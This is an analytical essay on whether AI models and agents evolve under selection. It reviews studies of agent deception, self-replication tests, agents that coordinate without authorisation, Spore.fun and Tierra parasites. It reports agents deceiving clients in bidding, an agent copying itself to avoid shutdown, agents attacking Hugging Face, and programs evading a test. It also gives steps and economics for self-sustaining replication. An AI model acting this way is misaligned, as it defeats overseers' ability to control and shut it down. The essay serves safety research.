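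Pilgrim and colleagues measured the correlation at 0.82 across all 1,751 agents. It was almost as strong in the neutral condition, at 0.78, so selection didn't create it. It comes from how the model does arithmetic without a calculator. If the agents had been able to use one, a short answer could have been as accurate as a long one, G_at would have been near zero, and the same token price would have done little harm.

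The equation is only a rough guide to this experiment. G counts only the variation that offspring inherit, whereas 0.82 is a correlation between how agents behaved. *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations* adds that the result relies on normally distributed genotypes. Accuracy can't be normally distributed when many agents are close to 0% or 100%. G also changes as selection proceeds. Once one lineage makes up 93% of a population, much of the original variation is gone, and further change depends mostly on new rewrites. The equation also leaves out mutation bias, which would need a separate term.

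Even so, the equation is useful for thinking about agents that people buy. *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* uses it to separate the traits that pollinators select directly from those that change along with them. A marketplace operator could use it the same way for refund agents. If shops choose agents for speed, and the fastest ones skip the check for repeated claims, then fraud checks will become rarer even if every shop owner says she wants them. Someone would have to measure which traits go together in the agents on sale, because the buyers' criteria would not reveal this.

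### Competition without reproduction

Two other experiments often come up in this discussion because they report that competition makes AI systems less honest, but variants do not compete to leave more copies in either experiment.

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents bid for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each agent had a private description of its actual abilities. A client, played by GPT-4o, saw only the agents' public claims and chose a winner. Another copy of GPT-4o compared those claims with the private descriptions. After a session, an agent reviewed what had happened, rewrote its own instructions and bid again.

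After the rewriting, the agents won far more bids. When the instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48% and Qwen3-Max's from 8% to 44%. Deception also increased. For GPT-5, the share of conversational turns containing a deceptive claim rose from 64% to 78%. But deception was already common before the rewriting, when the agents made at least one false claim in 84% to 98% of sessions, depending on the model and on whether they had permission to deceive.

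Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", which in evolutionary game theory means a strategy that no rare alternative can displace once nearly everyone uses it. Testing for this requires a population in which an honest minority could grow or shrink. In their study, each agent rewrote its instructions once and no agent left more copies than another, so the process was learning from experience rather than selection. Such learning could supply variants for selection to act on if the owner of a successful bidder published the bidder's new instructions and others copied them.

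The evidence that honesty is a disadvantage is also mixed. When Ying and colleagues told agents to look for truthful strategies, Gemini won every bid. But the auditor counted more false claims per session from these agents than from agents without this guidance, so the label "honesty-guided" refers to their instructions and doesn't mean they behaved more honestly.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, changed model weights instead of prompts. They had two open-weight models, one Qwen and one Llama with 8 billion weights each, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and twenty simulated readers chose between them. El and Zou then trained an adapter on the version that most readers preferred. In a variant, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments.

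The trained models were more persuasive. When El and Zou showed people pairs of sales pitches, they chose the trained Llama model's pitch over the original's 56.2% of the time. Training also increased some kind of harmful content in nine out of ten comparisons. The most quoted result is a 188.6% rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%. The same training reduced disinformation in Llama's posts from 7.78% to 5.53%.

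The preferred version influences what the model writes later by serving as a training example for that one model. Discarding the less popular version resembles selection, but no population of models competed for readers, with the winners copied and the losers replaced. The closest link with Pilgrim and colleagues' result is that pressure on one measured outcome changed others that nobody had asked for. The fall for Llama suggests that the direction of change can depend on the model.

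### When a benchmark chooses the parents

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a reproducing population of coding agents that edit their own scaffolds. The program picks a parent from an archive. The parent reads the logs of its own failures, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code. The program then tests the new agent on coding problems and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, since an agent without that ability can't produce offspring.

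After 80 rounds, the best score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, another set. These results are from 2025, and an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did the editing. The model's weights never changed, so all the inherited improvement was in the code around it, such as better editing tools and ways to handle long texts. Versions of the system without self-modification or without the archive did worse.

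People decided what counted as success by choosing the benchmark and writing the rule for picking parents, and the agents couldn't edit either. This is nearly a pure case of the breeder scenario. The rule favours agents with high scores but lowers an agent's chances as it accumulates children, so that lines with few descendants also get picked. A list of trending projects tends to favour those already copied often, because each new fork can make the original more visible.

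Later systems alter parts of this design. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. This could favour an agent with a mediocre score if its descendants do well. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, in which the procedure for making modifications can itself be modified.

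Selection doesn't always improve a population of AI components, even when people design it to do so. Kumaresan (2026), in *Decomposing Evolutionary Mixture-of-LoRA Architectures*, gave a small language model sixteen adapters and a router that chose four of them for each token. Ordinary training improved the adapters throughout. In some runs, the program also removed the weakest adapters, blended part of each one's weights into a similar adapter, and replaced them with mutated copies of the fittest.

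This cycle of death and replacement made the model slightly worse at predicting text. Its prediction error rose by about 0.028 nats, equivalent to a 2.8% rise in perplexity (roughly, the number of next tokens the model is choosing between). The p-value was 0.047 in one comparison and 0.074 in another. All of the gain that Kumaresan had first credited to the full system came from an improved router, which had nothing to do with evolution.

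In a simpler artificial task, Kumaresan compared evolutionary search with gradient training, the method used for fine-tuning. Evolutionary search clearly did better only when the adapters could already do their tasks and the router had to select the right ones. In that case it closed 55.9% of the gap between random and perfect routing, while gradient training closed 0.2%. When both methods continued from a partly trained system, gradient training improved it and evolutionary search made it worse.

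The router result arises because, once a router has picked four adapters, the gradient shows how to adjust those four but gives no information about the twelve left out, which trial and error can test. Within an adapter, the gradient gives a direction for adjusting every weight at once, while a fitness score only ranks whole adapters. This single-author study used a model of about 150 million weights and three repetitions of the main experiment, so it can't establish how larger systems behave. It does suggest that selection is most useful where someone must choose between finished alternatives, as a shop owner does on a marketplace.

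### Evidence from real hubs and marketplaces

To measure selection on a real hub, researchers would have to show that some behaviour helps a variant spread, independently of its maker's reputation or release date. Simulations by Kim and colleagues suggest that these effects are hard to separate. They set up a market with seven question-answering systems and ten simulated users, who changed their preferences based only on whether answers were correct. Qwen3, which had by far the best benchmark score, received 57.8% of questions in the second half of the simulation when it was available from the start, but 36.0% when it was introduced at the halfway point.

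Entering late mattered far less for DeepSeek V3.2, a middling system, which received 12.0% of questions as a late entrant and 11.6% as an established one. These figures come from ten users and are only illustrative, but they show that the same system can end up with very different market shares, even when nobody cares about brands.

Real download counts are more distorted. OPT-125M is popular because automated tests download it. The ClawHavoc attackers evidently expected familiar names and inflated counts to attract users, though this doesn't show how many users responded.

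Trust in a brand can also spread its models' behaviour. If developers choose Qwen because they trust the name, the models' habits spread through their derivatives, including habits that no developer noticed. Such a habit would covary with the number of descendants across makers, but the covariance would disappear among models from the same maker.

Models with their safeguards removed offer a better comparison. They share a base and often a name with the original, which is usually free on the same hub, so someone who downloads the altered version probably wants the difference in behaviour. The maker of a removal tool told the Financial Times that there had been 13 million downloads, which suggests demand for that behaviour. But the claimed number comes from an interested party, and downloads don't show whether these models have more descendants than their unmodified relatives.

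Researchers could test this more directly with existing data. They could combine Laufer and colleagues' family trees with Tamura and colleagues' test results, then regress each model's number of derivatives on its test scores, size, maker and release date. The slope for each trait would estimate its selection gradient, the β in the breeder's equation. Unmeasured traits could still bias these estimates, and so could early popularity that led to more popularity.

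A marketplace could get a cleaner answer by experiment. It could list two refund agents that differ only in the approval step, under equally unfamiliar names, and show them to each shop in random order. With enough shops, luck in placement would average out, and a lasting difference in installs would measure how much the approval step reduces installs.

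## When a system copies itself

In an experiment like that, a shop owner would still have chosen to install each new copy of the refund agent. An agent with access to a server and a payment account could in principle set up the next copy itself. People use "self-replication" to mean several different things, and some disagreements about the evidence come from confusing them.

### Four grades of replication

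The refund agent can illustrate four grades of replication:

- Copying by people: a shop owner installs the agent or a developer forks it, and the agent does nothing towards it.
- Copying on instruction: a shop owner tells her agent to set up a second one for her other shop. The agent rents a server, transfers the files and starts the program.
- Copying without instruction: the agent sets up a second copy although nobody asked for one, perhaps because a helper would clear its backlog of claims sooner.
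- A self-sustaining population: the agents earn enough to pay for their own computers and to replace copies that stop working, so their numbers hold up without human help.

A self-sustaining population doesn't require copying without instruction. It could keep going by following a standing order to copy that somebody wrote years earlier.

The grades also depend on how much of the system the copy has to include. A refund agent that rents a closed model can copy only its scaffold, so the original and the copy depend on the same provider. Pan, Dai and colleagues therefore worked mainly with open-weight models when they tested self-replication. They required the copy to run on another machine, have the same functions as the original, and keep running if the original stopped. This standard is stricter than evolution requires, since Spiegelman's RNA evolved while depending on a supplied enzyme.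 But it's sensible for anyone who wants to know whether people could still switch the system off.

### A test of copying on instruction

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues tested 32 models from developers including Meta, Alibaba and Mistral. Their earlier study, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), covered two.

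Each model ran in the same scaffold, which let it type commands into a container, a sealed-off virtual machine on the researchers' server, and read the results. The researchers told the agent to replicate itself in a second container and gave it the address and password of a login service. When the agent logged in, the service started the second container, which had one processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The agent then had to transfer its weights and code, install the necessary software, and start the model and the scaffold.

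A trial succeeded if the model and the scaffold were both running in the new container and the copy answered a greeting. Models with more than 30 billion weights had two hours and smaller ones had 40 minutes. Nobody helped during a trial, and each model had ten trials.

Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded in copying themselves at least once. The best two, Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411 (123 billion weights) and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (about a quarter as many), each succeeded in 70% of trials. A Qwen model with 14 billion weights, which a good home computer can run, succeeded in 30%. Models with higher scores on a general benchmark tended to do better (correlation 0.69).

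Ten trials give only a rough success rate, since seven successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 35% and 93%. A model that would succeed one time in ten has a 35% chance of failing all ten trials, so some of the 21 systems that never succeeded may be able to copy themselves. All the models came out between May 2024 and January 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

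The test's main weakness is how much the researchers supplied. The agent's project folder already contained the weights, the source code, a list of required software and a script for starting the model. The researchers deliberately left some items off the software list, so the agent had to notice what was missing. They also wrote instructions for a person doing the same job, which the agents didn't see. Most of the steps need only a command or two.

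In one successful run, Qwen2.5-72B planned at its fifteenth step to start the model "using the correct script", and it found the script's name after two more rounds of looking around. Finding it required some persistence, and the whole run took 32 steps, but somebody had already written the script for this purpose. The agent also had free use of suitable hardware and didn't need to hide from anyone.

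Pan and colleagues contrast their results with those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose stronger models had completed only a few of the steps in similar tests. They suspect that the companies' scaffolds didn't bring out everything the models could do. But the tasks also differed. In Pan and colleagues' own comparison, OpenAI's test involved a Bitcoin wallet and DeepMind's involved Google's cloud service, while theirs used a simplified login service on a local network. Their test was harder in one respect, because the system had to install its own weights and scaffold, while the agent in the companies' tests had to install a small standard model.

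The copy in this test was also unlikely to make another copy. It started as a service waiting for tasks, and the order to replicate was in a message to the original, outside the project folder. Pan and colleagues point out that the copy could replicate further. It would need the order, the password and another container. The copy therefore inherited the ability to replicate but not the tendency to, unless the original passed the order on. Natural selection could favour systems that copy themselves more only if that tendency were heritable too.

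### Progress on the component skills

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests each of the skills needed for self-replication separately. Its benchmark, RepliBench, has 20 evaluations, with tasks such as buying cloud computing and passing the identity checks that financial services require. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the evaluations, which cover getting a model's weights, getting a computer, putting a copy of the model on it and keeping the copy there.

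In early 2023 the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time on these 11 evaluations, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. AISI's report covers models released up to October 2025, so the 60% figure is probably too low for 2026 models.

AISI cautions that the tasks are simplified versions of real ones and that the models it tested were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. A system would have to complete several stages in sequence, undetected. If it had an independent 60% chance of completing each of four stages, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. An agent could improve its odds by retrying a failed stage, but each attempt would give a bank or cloud provider another chance to notice.

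The models did best at obtaining money and computers, and struggled to put a copy on a new machine and keep it there. Pan and colleagues' systems used older and mostly weaker models but managed to start a copy on a new machine, probably because they had a prepared container and a start-up script. The two results are hard to compare directly because AISI keeps the details of its riskier tasks private.

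The first obstacle, obtaining the weights, matters mainly for closed models, since an agent could download an open-weight model like anyone else. AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to eight months. If so, open models would have matched the 60% that closed models reached in summer 2025 by about spring 2026, though the lag on these skills could be longer.

### Copying without instruction

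AISI says there is no evidence yet of models trying to replicate spontaneously. But Müller and colleagues cite Pan's study for the claim that AI systems have already replicated "without explicit prompting". The study's eleven successes out of 32 can't support that claim, because the researchers told each of those systems to replicate.

The claim is based on a separate scenario in the same study, in which Pan and colleagues gave an agent an unrelated task and let it discover from its surroundings that people intended to shut it down. They report that in some cases the agent then succeeded in copying itself to another machine so that it could keep pursuing its long-term goal.

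Whether this counts as spontaneous depends on how much of the situation the researchers may arrange. Nobody told the agent to copy itself, but the researchers had given it a goal, told it about a shutdown and provided a machine it could copy itself to. The scenario is therefore reasonable evidence that a model can come up with copying itself as a means to another goal. It provides little evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use, where those three conditions rarely occur together.

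In July 2026, a much larger group of agents did things nobody had told them to do. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test in which each agent was supposed to work alone, but many found a way to leave messages for one another, and some went on to attack Hugging Face. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files.

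The number of agents on the board grew quickly over several days. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for the test, and many more joined the board after it launched additional batches on 10 and 11 July. Neither METR's summary of its findings nor the account of events in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent setting up a copy of itself, although the growth could look like replication. On this evidence, people did the copying, on a very large scale.

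Information did spread from agent to agent. According to METR, one agent gave a dossier of its unfinished work to a later agent with the same task, and the later agent took a similar name and went on to coordinate hundreds of others. Agents also adopted goals from messages they read, so a method could outlast the run that produced it.

The habit of leaving messages may also have passed through training. OpenAI unintentionally erased an earlier board when it rebuilt the affected server in early July, and agents had created a new one by 8 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, these agents ran a model that had trained while the earlier board existed. OpenAI also found that serious cases of unauthorised communication became more frequent during a training run that contributed to this model.

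Most of the messages came from agents that were stuck. OpenAI reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board had never been solved by any of its models. The agents sought help because it seemed useful for their tasks, and an agent might copy itself for the same reason. An operator therefore can't assume that an agent won't copy itself just because nobody has asked it to.

### When a population can pay for itself

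An agent that can copy itself still needs a computer to run the copy on. Suppose each running instance earns e dollars a day and costs c dollars a day to run, and that starting a new one costs s dollars. If an instance spends its whole surplus on copies, it can fund

b = (e − c)/s

copies a day. Suppose also that a fraction d of the instances disappears each day, because a host shuts them down, a payment service closes their accounts or they simply break. If there are N instances, the number changes at a rate of

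dN/dt = (b − d)N

per day, so that N(t) = N(0)·exp((b − d)t). The population grows only if (e − c)/s is greater than d.

For an illustrative case, let an instance earn $60 a day, cost $48 to run and cost $120 to start. Its surplus is $12, which funds 0.1 copies a day, or one copy every ten days. The result then depends on how long an instance lasts:

| Share removed per day | Average life | Surplus over that life | Copies it can fund | 100 instances become, after 30 days |
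|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5 days | $60 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.10 | 10 days | $120 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 20 days | $240 | 2 | 448 |

At a removal rate of 0.05, the population doubles in about 14 days, since ln 2 divided by 0.05 is 13.9. At 0.20, it halves about every week. The population dies out if instances don't, on average, last long enough to pay for their own replacements, much as an infection dies out if each patient infects fewer than one other person.

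Small changes in earnings or costs make a large difference when margins are thin. If earnings fall by 10%, to $54 a day, the surplus halves and funds only 0.05 copies a day, so growth stops even at the lowest removal rate in the table. The daily running cost of $48 would rent one processor at $2 an hour. At the $3 an hour assumed earlier for hardware, an instance earning $60 a day would lose $12 a day and couldn't fund any copies.

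The calculation assumes that every instance earns the same, that new copies work as well as old ones from the first day, and that removals are independent. A host that discovered one copy would probably look for the others, so removals would come in bursts. An agent might also have to spend some of its surplus on repairs or on replacing closed accounts.

Another assumption is that earnings stay the same as the population grows. Suppose instead that customers spend a fixed total of M dollars a day, which the instances share equally, so that each earns M/N. Growth then stops when

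N = M/(c + sd)

If M is $6,000, a hundred instances earn $60 each, as before. At a removal rate of 0.05, the population would stop growing at about 111 instances, because 6,000/(48 + 6) is about 111. The 14-day doubling time therefore applies only while there is plenty of unmet demand.

Luck matters too while the population is small. If copying and removal happen at random, at average rates of 0.1 and 0.05 per instance per day, a population that starts with one instance has a 50% chance of dying out, even though it grows on average. Starting with ten instances reduces that chance to about 0.1%.

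The formula applies whether people or the agents do the work. If a company deploys refund agents, renews their accounts and spends the profits on more of them, the number of agents can grow this way even though people make every copy. For the population to sustain itself without human help, the agents would have to earn the money, pay the bills and start their replacements themselves. A rule that a person must approve each new deployment would interrupt this process even if the agents were profitable.

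Agents could also take over hardware instead of paying for it. Müller and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint in which models copied themselves by exploiting weaknesses in other machines. Copying this way would bring c and s close to zero, so whether the population grew would depend on the removal rate.

### Spore.fun

In December 2024, Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, which rents out computing power, launched Spore.fun to try to create a self-sustaining population of AI agents. Its rule was that only AI should create AI. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) covers the project until spring 2025. It draws on 17,214 social media posts by the original agent, payments traced on the blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly) and interviews with two of the developers.

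Each agent was a language model in an open scaffold called ElizaOS. It ran in a protected part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't inspect. At launch, an agent issued its own memecoin, a cryptocurrency token that people buy mostly as a joke or a gamble, and promoted it on the social network X. Money from the token was supposed to pay for the agent's computing. If the total value of its tokens reached $500,000, a program copied the agent's settings into new agents, each with its own wallet and token. The design also called for random changes to those settings, such as how often an agent posted. An agent that missed the target within a set period, such as 14 days, was supposed to delete itself.

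Hu and Rong found that much of Spore.fun ran as designed. Agents issued tokens, posted on X and produced offspring when their tokens passed the threshold. They were copied on instruction, in the sense that a fixed routine in the project's code did the copying and the language model didn't have to decide to reproduce or work out how.

People supplied much of the rest. All the money came from traders, who bought a token hoping its price would rise. One developer recalled that the market was "so hot" that money poured into the first two offspring, Adam and Eve, almost as soon as their tokens appeared. Hu and Rong conclude that public attention could matter more to an agent's prospects than anything in its settings. In the growth formula, e would then be a burst of speculative money at the start of an agent's life instead of a steady income.

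Other traders nearly ended the experiment. "Snipers", some of them automated, watched the wallets that funded new tokens and bought most of the supply the moment it went on sale. Hu and Rong write that the sniping wiped out the first generation, although the original agent survived. The developers responded by spreading the money over seven possible launches and keeping the one that snipers had affected least. When ordinary buyers complained, the developers switched to staggered launches, and the agent revealed a token's address only if early purchases looked normal. Hu and Rong describe the contest as an evolutionary arms race, but people wrote the agents' improvements.

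People also influenced what the offspring were like. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) describes a system in which holders of a parent's token voted on its offspring's characteristics and purpose. Adam and Eve had identical code, but their posts diverged after about two weeks of separate conversations on X. Adam rejected a proposal to let the community shape its offspring, while Eve welcomed it. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to Adam and Eve's different memories and the randomness of language models, not to intention. Tong then wrote the difference up as two sets of rules, one for each line of descent. It's unclear how much of the difference the next generation would have inherited without those rules.

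The developers kept a switch that could shut down any agent. X could do almost as much damage by closing an agent's account under its rules, which limited automated posting and required some automated accounts to have a verified phone number. The protected processor prevented outsiders from tampering with an agent's program, but it could not prevent the agent from losing its audience if X closed the account.

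The original agent had two offspring. The next three generations contained six, four and one, and then the line ended. The average number of offspring per agent rose from two to three, then fell to 0.67, 0.25 and zero. Thirteen offspring are too few to separate selection from luck. Hu and Rong acknowledge that the project didn't achieve the continuing novelty its creators had hoped for.

By 18 May 2025 all thirteen were dead. The original was still running. Its tokens were worth $1.1 million in total, and its wallet held $114,072. If it could spend the money in its wallet at face value, it could pay the $48 a day from the earlier example for about six and a half years without producing another copy.

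## Does this environment lead to uncontrolled evolution?

Spore.fun's agents varied, passed on their settings and reproduced only if their tokens did well, yet the original's descendants died out within four generations. Lewontin's conditions don't by themselves make a population of agents dangerous, or even durable. Anyone who expects open models and agents to evolve out of control needs a longer argument, and it has six steps:

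1. Variants of a model or agent pass their differences on to later copies.
2. Some of these differences affect how many copies a variant leaves.
3. Populations of models and agents therefore evolve.
4. In an open environment, nobody controls reproduction.
5. Selection that nobody controls favours selfish traits, such as deceiving people and capturing resources.
6. Harm therefore follows unless somebody controls replication.

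Hendrycks supplies part of this argument and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry supply the rest. They disagree about the fourth step and about the remedy.

### Where the six steps come from

All four writers accept the first three steps. In an appendix, Hendrycks makes the second step more exact by specifying that the trait must help cause the extra copies. Nobody has yet shown this causal link on a real hub, so the evidence for the second step comes mostly from experiments such as the simulated market of arithmetic agents.

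The fourth step comes from Müller and colleagues. In a passage quoted in Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, they describe open weights and agent templates as easy to copy and change, with users, hobbyists and competitors all influencing which versions succeed. They write that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". They also expect AI systems to create some of the variation. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, they argue that a language model could predict which functions it needs to replicate and survive, then find code that provides them.

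Hendrycks's argument doesn't need the fourth step, because he thinks it matters little who formally controls reproduction if competition dictates their choices. A shop owner might prefer a cautious refund agent but buy a reckless one because her rivals are using it to cut costs. On this view, nearly all commercial AI development is already natural selection, in closed companies as much as on public hubs. He adds that anyone who calls this selection negligible has to show that adaptation will be slow, that there won't be many different agents and that they won't compete much.

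For the fifth step, Hendrycks compares an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught breaking it. The second has more options, so it will generally do better. He also imagines one agent that is easy to switch off and another that has become part of its owner's daily business. Owners will switch off the first more often, and the second will remain to be copied.

But Hendrycks defines selfishness very broadly. His definition includes an agent that automates a task and leaves people jobless, and one so charming that its owner doesn't want to delete it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to interpret. This makes the fifth step almost true by definition, but the sixth no longer follows. Spreadsheets, for example, displaced clerks,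 but people didn't lose control of spreadsheets. If "selfish" means deceiving people, resisting shutdown or taking resources, harm is much more likely to follow, but then someone has to show that selection favours those traits.

The writers also differ over the remedy. Müller and colleagues want human control of AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete", in the words of the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works. Hendrycks puts more weight on agents' motivations and on institutions that reward cooperation. The worst outcomes he describes depend on agents more intelligent than people, whereas Müller and colleagues think evolving systems could become dangerous well before that.

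### Parasites in Tierra

For decades, researchers have run experiments in which computer programs reproduce and compete, and these give some evidence on the fifth step. The best known is Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990. He wrote an 80-instruction program that copied itself, and placed it in a block of computer memory. Random errors altered the copies. When the memory filled up, a routine called the reaper deleted programs, starting with the oldest and the most error-prone. Nobody scored the programs, so a program succeeded if it left copies before the reaper deleted it.

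Ray's program first measured its length by finding the markers at its beginning and end. It then reserved that much memory for its offspring and called a copying routine, which transferred the instructions one at a time. A program found such routines by searching nearby memory for a matching pattern. Programs could run one another's code but not overwrite it.

This made parasites possible. The marker at the start of the copying routine differed by one instruction from the marker at the end of the program. If a mutation turned the first into the second, the program measured itself as 45 instructions long and produced an offspring of that length, without a copying routine. The offspring couldn't reproduce alone, but beside a complete program it could find and run its neighbour's copying routine. A parasite had 45 instructions to copy and its host had 80, so with equal processor time the parasite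 could make nearly 1.8 copies for every one its host made.

The parasites couldn't take over completely, because they failed wherever hosts became rare. Some hosts evolved resistance. Later, "hyperparasites" appeared that exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran a hyperparasite's copying routine, the routine replaced the parasite's record of its own position and length, and from then on the parasite used its processor time to copy the hyperparasite.

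Tierra supports the fifth step, since selfish programs appeared without anyone designing or rewarding them. But they depended on Ray's rule that a program could run another program's code. Agents that install skills from a public catalogue can similarly run code from others, although an agent's owner can prevent this.

### Avida and evolving neural networks

Avida, which followed Tierra a few years later, gave each program its own memory and added a reward. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* (Shvartzman and Ram, 2024) explains that a program in Avida receives processor time according to how well it performs logic operations, such as deciding whether exactly one of two inputs is true. The programs still copy themselves, but the experimenter chooses which tasks are rewarded with the processor time they need to do so. In the standard version,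 programs can't use a neighbour's copying routine, so parasites like Tierra's don't arise unless researchers add a way for programs to infect one another.

In 2003, Richard Lenski and colleagues studied how complicated abilities evolve by rewarding self-replicating computer programs for performing logic functions. The hardest of nine functions evolved in 23 of 50 populations when all nine were rewarded, but in none of 50 when only the hardest was rewarded. An elaborate form of deception would probably also need useful intermediate stages if it had to evolve from nothing.

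Self-copying programs have evolved to evade a test without understanding that they were being tested. Charles Ofria, one of the designers of Avida, the software in which they ran, wanted to stop the programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. His software put every new mutant into a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. This worked for a while, but then copying speeds began to rise again. The programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received inputs that occurred only in the test, and to copy at full speed everywhere else. Selection produced this behaviour because the only fast mutants that survived the test were those that happened to stop copying on its inputs.

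Shvartzman and Ram's own experiment is closer to modern AI, because the individuals were small neural networks. They evolved 1,000 of them for 6,000 generations. Each network learned to recognise handwritten digits and to copy a string of 100 bits that encoded its own design. Networks that recognised digits better had more offspring, and mistakes in copying the string became mutations. Training minimised a combined error:

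ℓ = αℓ_X + (1 − α)ℓ_g

Here ℓ_X is the error on the digits, ℓ_g is the copying error and α is the weight given to the digits. Because the design included α, a lineage could evolve to copy itself more or less carefully, and the mutation rate did evolve. But the networks had no way to exploit one another, so parasites couldn't appear however long the experiment ran.

These worlds suggest that evolving populations come to exploit whatever openings the environment leaves, but they are a poor guide to how often trained models would do so. A single altered instruction could turn a Tierra program into a parasite, while a language model's behaviour depends on billions of weights. A language model's offspring also inherit its trained weights, including whatever helpfulness, caution or dishonesty training has put there, whereas Shvartzman and Ram's networks inherited only a design and learned everything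 else again.

The number of generations also differs. The longest lines of descent on Hugging Face run to nearly 40 generations, which is few for random mutation to produce anything complicated. But developers change models on purpose, and models can learn the idea of lying from the millions of stories about liars in their training data, so it doesn't have to evolve.

### The domestication objection

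Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but argue that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. His argument that AI systems evolve requires only the minimal sense, which includes selective breeding by people as well as selection in the wild. His argument that evolution produces selfishness relies on examples from the wild, such as lions that kill cubs fathered by rivals. Nobody chose which of those animals would breed, so his conclusion may not hold when people do the selecting.

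Dogs are Boudry and Friederich's main counterexample. People killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding, which made many breeds meek and obedient. This selection was severe, but it worked against selfishness. Boudry and Friederich think AI systems are in a similar position, because people decide which ones to develop and release. GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and competing with other models in the wild.

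They use "domestication" to mean only that people control reproduction. They say this doesn't make a system safe, because the outcome depends on what the breeders want. Fighting dogs are domesticated, and a weapon that an army had bred to kill would be too.

They support the distinction with a framework from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. It treats Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree and places each population in a space with several dimensions. Clear examples of natural selection are in one region and marginal ones are further out. Boudry and Friederich's measures apply to open models and agents roughly as follows:

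| Measure | Clear Darwinian case | Open models and agents |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of copying | High, with occasional random errors | Exact for files; most changes are deliberate |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Anything from one setting to a new base model |
| Route of inheritance | Mainly parent to offspring | Merges and skills also connect separate lineages |
| Reason for success | Mostly the individual's own traits | Traits, but also brand, ranking and release date |
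| Who selects | Nobody | People, ranking formulas and other software |

On these measures, the population is some way from the clear cases. The last row is the most important for Boudry and Friederich, who add it to the dimensions they list from Godfrey-Smith's book. They take it from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who used the same framework to describe how human culture became more deliberate. Hendrycks cites Godfrey-Smith to set aside the difference between natural and artificial selection. Boudry and Friederich reply that the difference affects which traits a population will evolve, though not whether it evolves. They're right, so "AI systems become selfish" doesn't automatically follow from "AI systems evolve".

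A population that is less Darwinian isn't necessarily less dangerous, though. Bacteria that swap resistance genes also fit the standard picture less well.

Boudry and Friederich also dispute Hendrycks's claim that competition overrides what people want. Flying became safer while airlines competed, because passengers cared about safety, regulators set standards and accidents were expensive. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer.

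The comparison works only if customers find out about failures. A plane crash is public, but a shop may never learn that its refund agent paid a false claim. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI is more opaque than a reactor, but argue that this doesn't make selection favour selfishness. Opacity alone doesn't, but it can let unwanted traits spread alongside wanted ones, as inaccuracy did in the simulated market. They themselves quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters".

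### Many breeders

Boudry extends the objection to the fourth step in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, an essay he condensed into a letter published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026. He argues that having many selectors is different from having none. Thousands of medieval farmers and dog owners produced crop varieties and breeds without a central plan, often without thinking about it. Boudry calls this a "multi-breeder scenario". In his view, people who select AI systems for hacking or for addictive conversation are breeders too, and the harm comes from their intentions, much as the harm from cigarettes comes from the people who design and sell them. He also expects breeders' varied tastes to pull AI systems in different directions, making it less likely that they all become selfish.

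This is a good answer if the fourth step means that nobody decides whether to make a given copy. At present, a person nearly always decides, or has set up the software that decides. But the step could also mean that nobody decides what the population becomes, in which case Boudry's examples support it. Breeders who liked flat faces produced dogs that struggle to breathe, though few of them can have wanted that. Refund agents could lose their approval step in the same way, through thousands of separate choices. The resulting agents would be harmful, but they would not be feral, or selfish in the narrow sense.

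The boundary between the two scenarios is also unclear. For instance, a marketplace where people approve 90% of new deployments doesn't obviously fit either one. Rana and Singh think the distinction is useful but will remain difficult to govern until someone translates it into measurable thresholds.

Müller and colleagues also object to the comparison with animals because farmers select for traits like milk or fur, which don't make an animal harder to control, while AI developers select for cognitive ability, which narrows the cognitive gap that lets people stay in charge. Boudry answers that decades of selection have made chess programs far better than any grandmaster and no harder to control. But a chess program can only output moves. An agent with a payment account and permission to install software can do more damage as it becomes more capable, even if it has no more desire for power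 than a chess program.

### Precaution and rare failures

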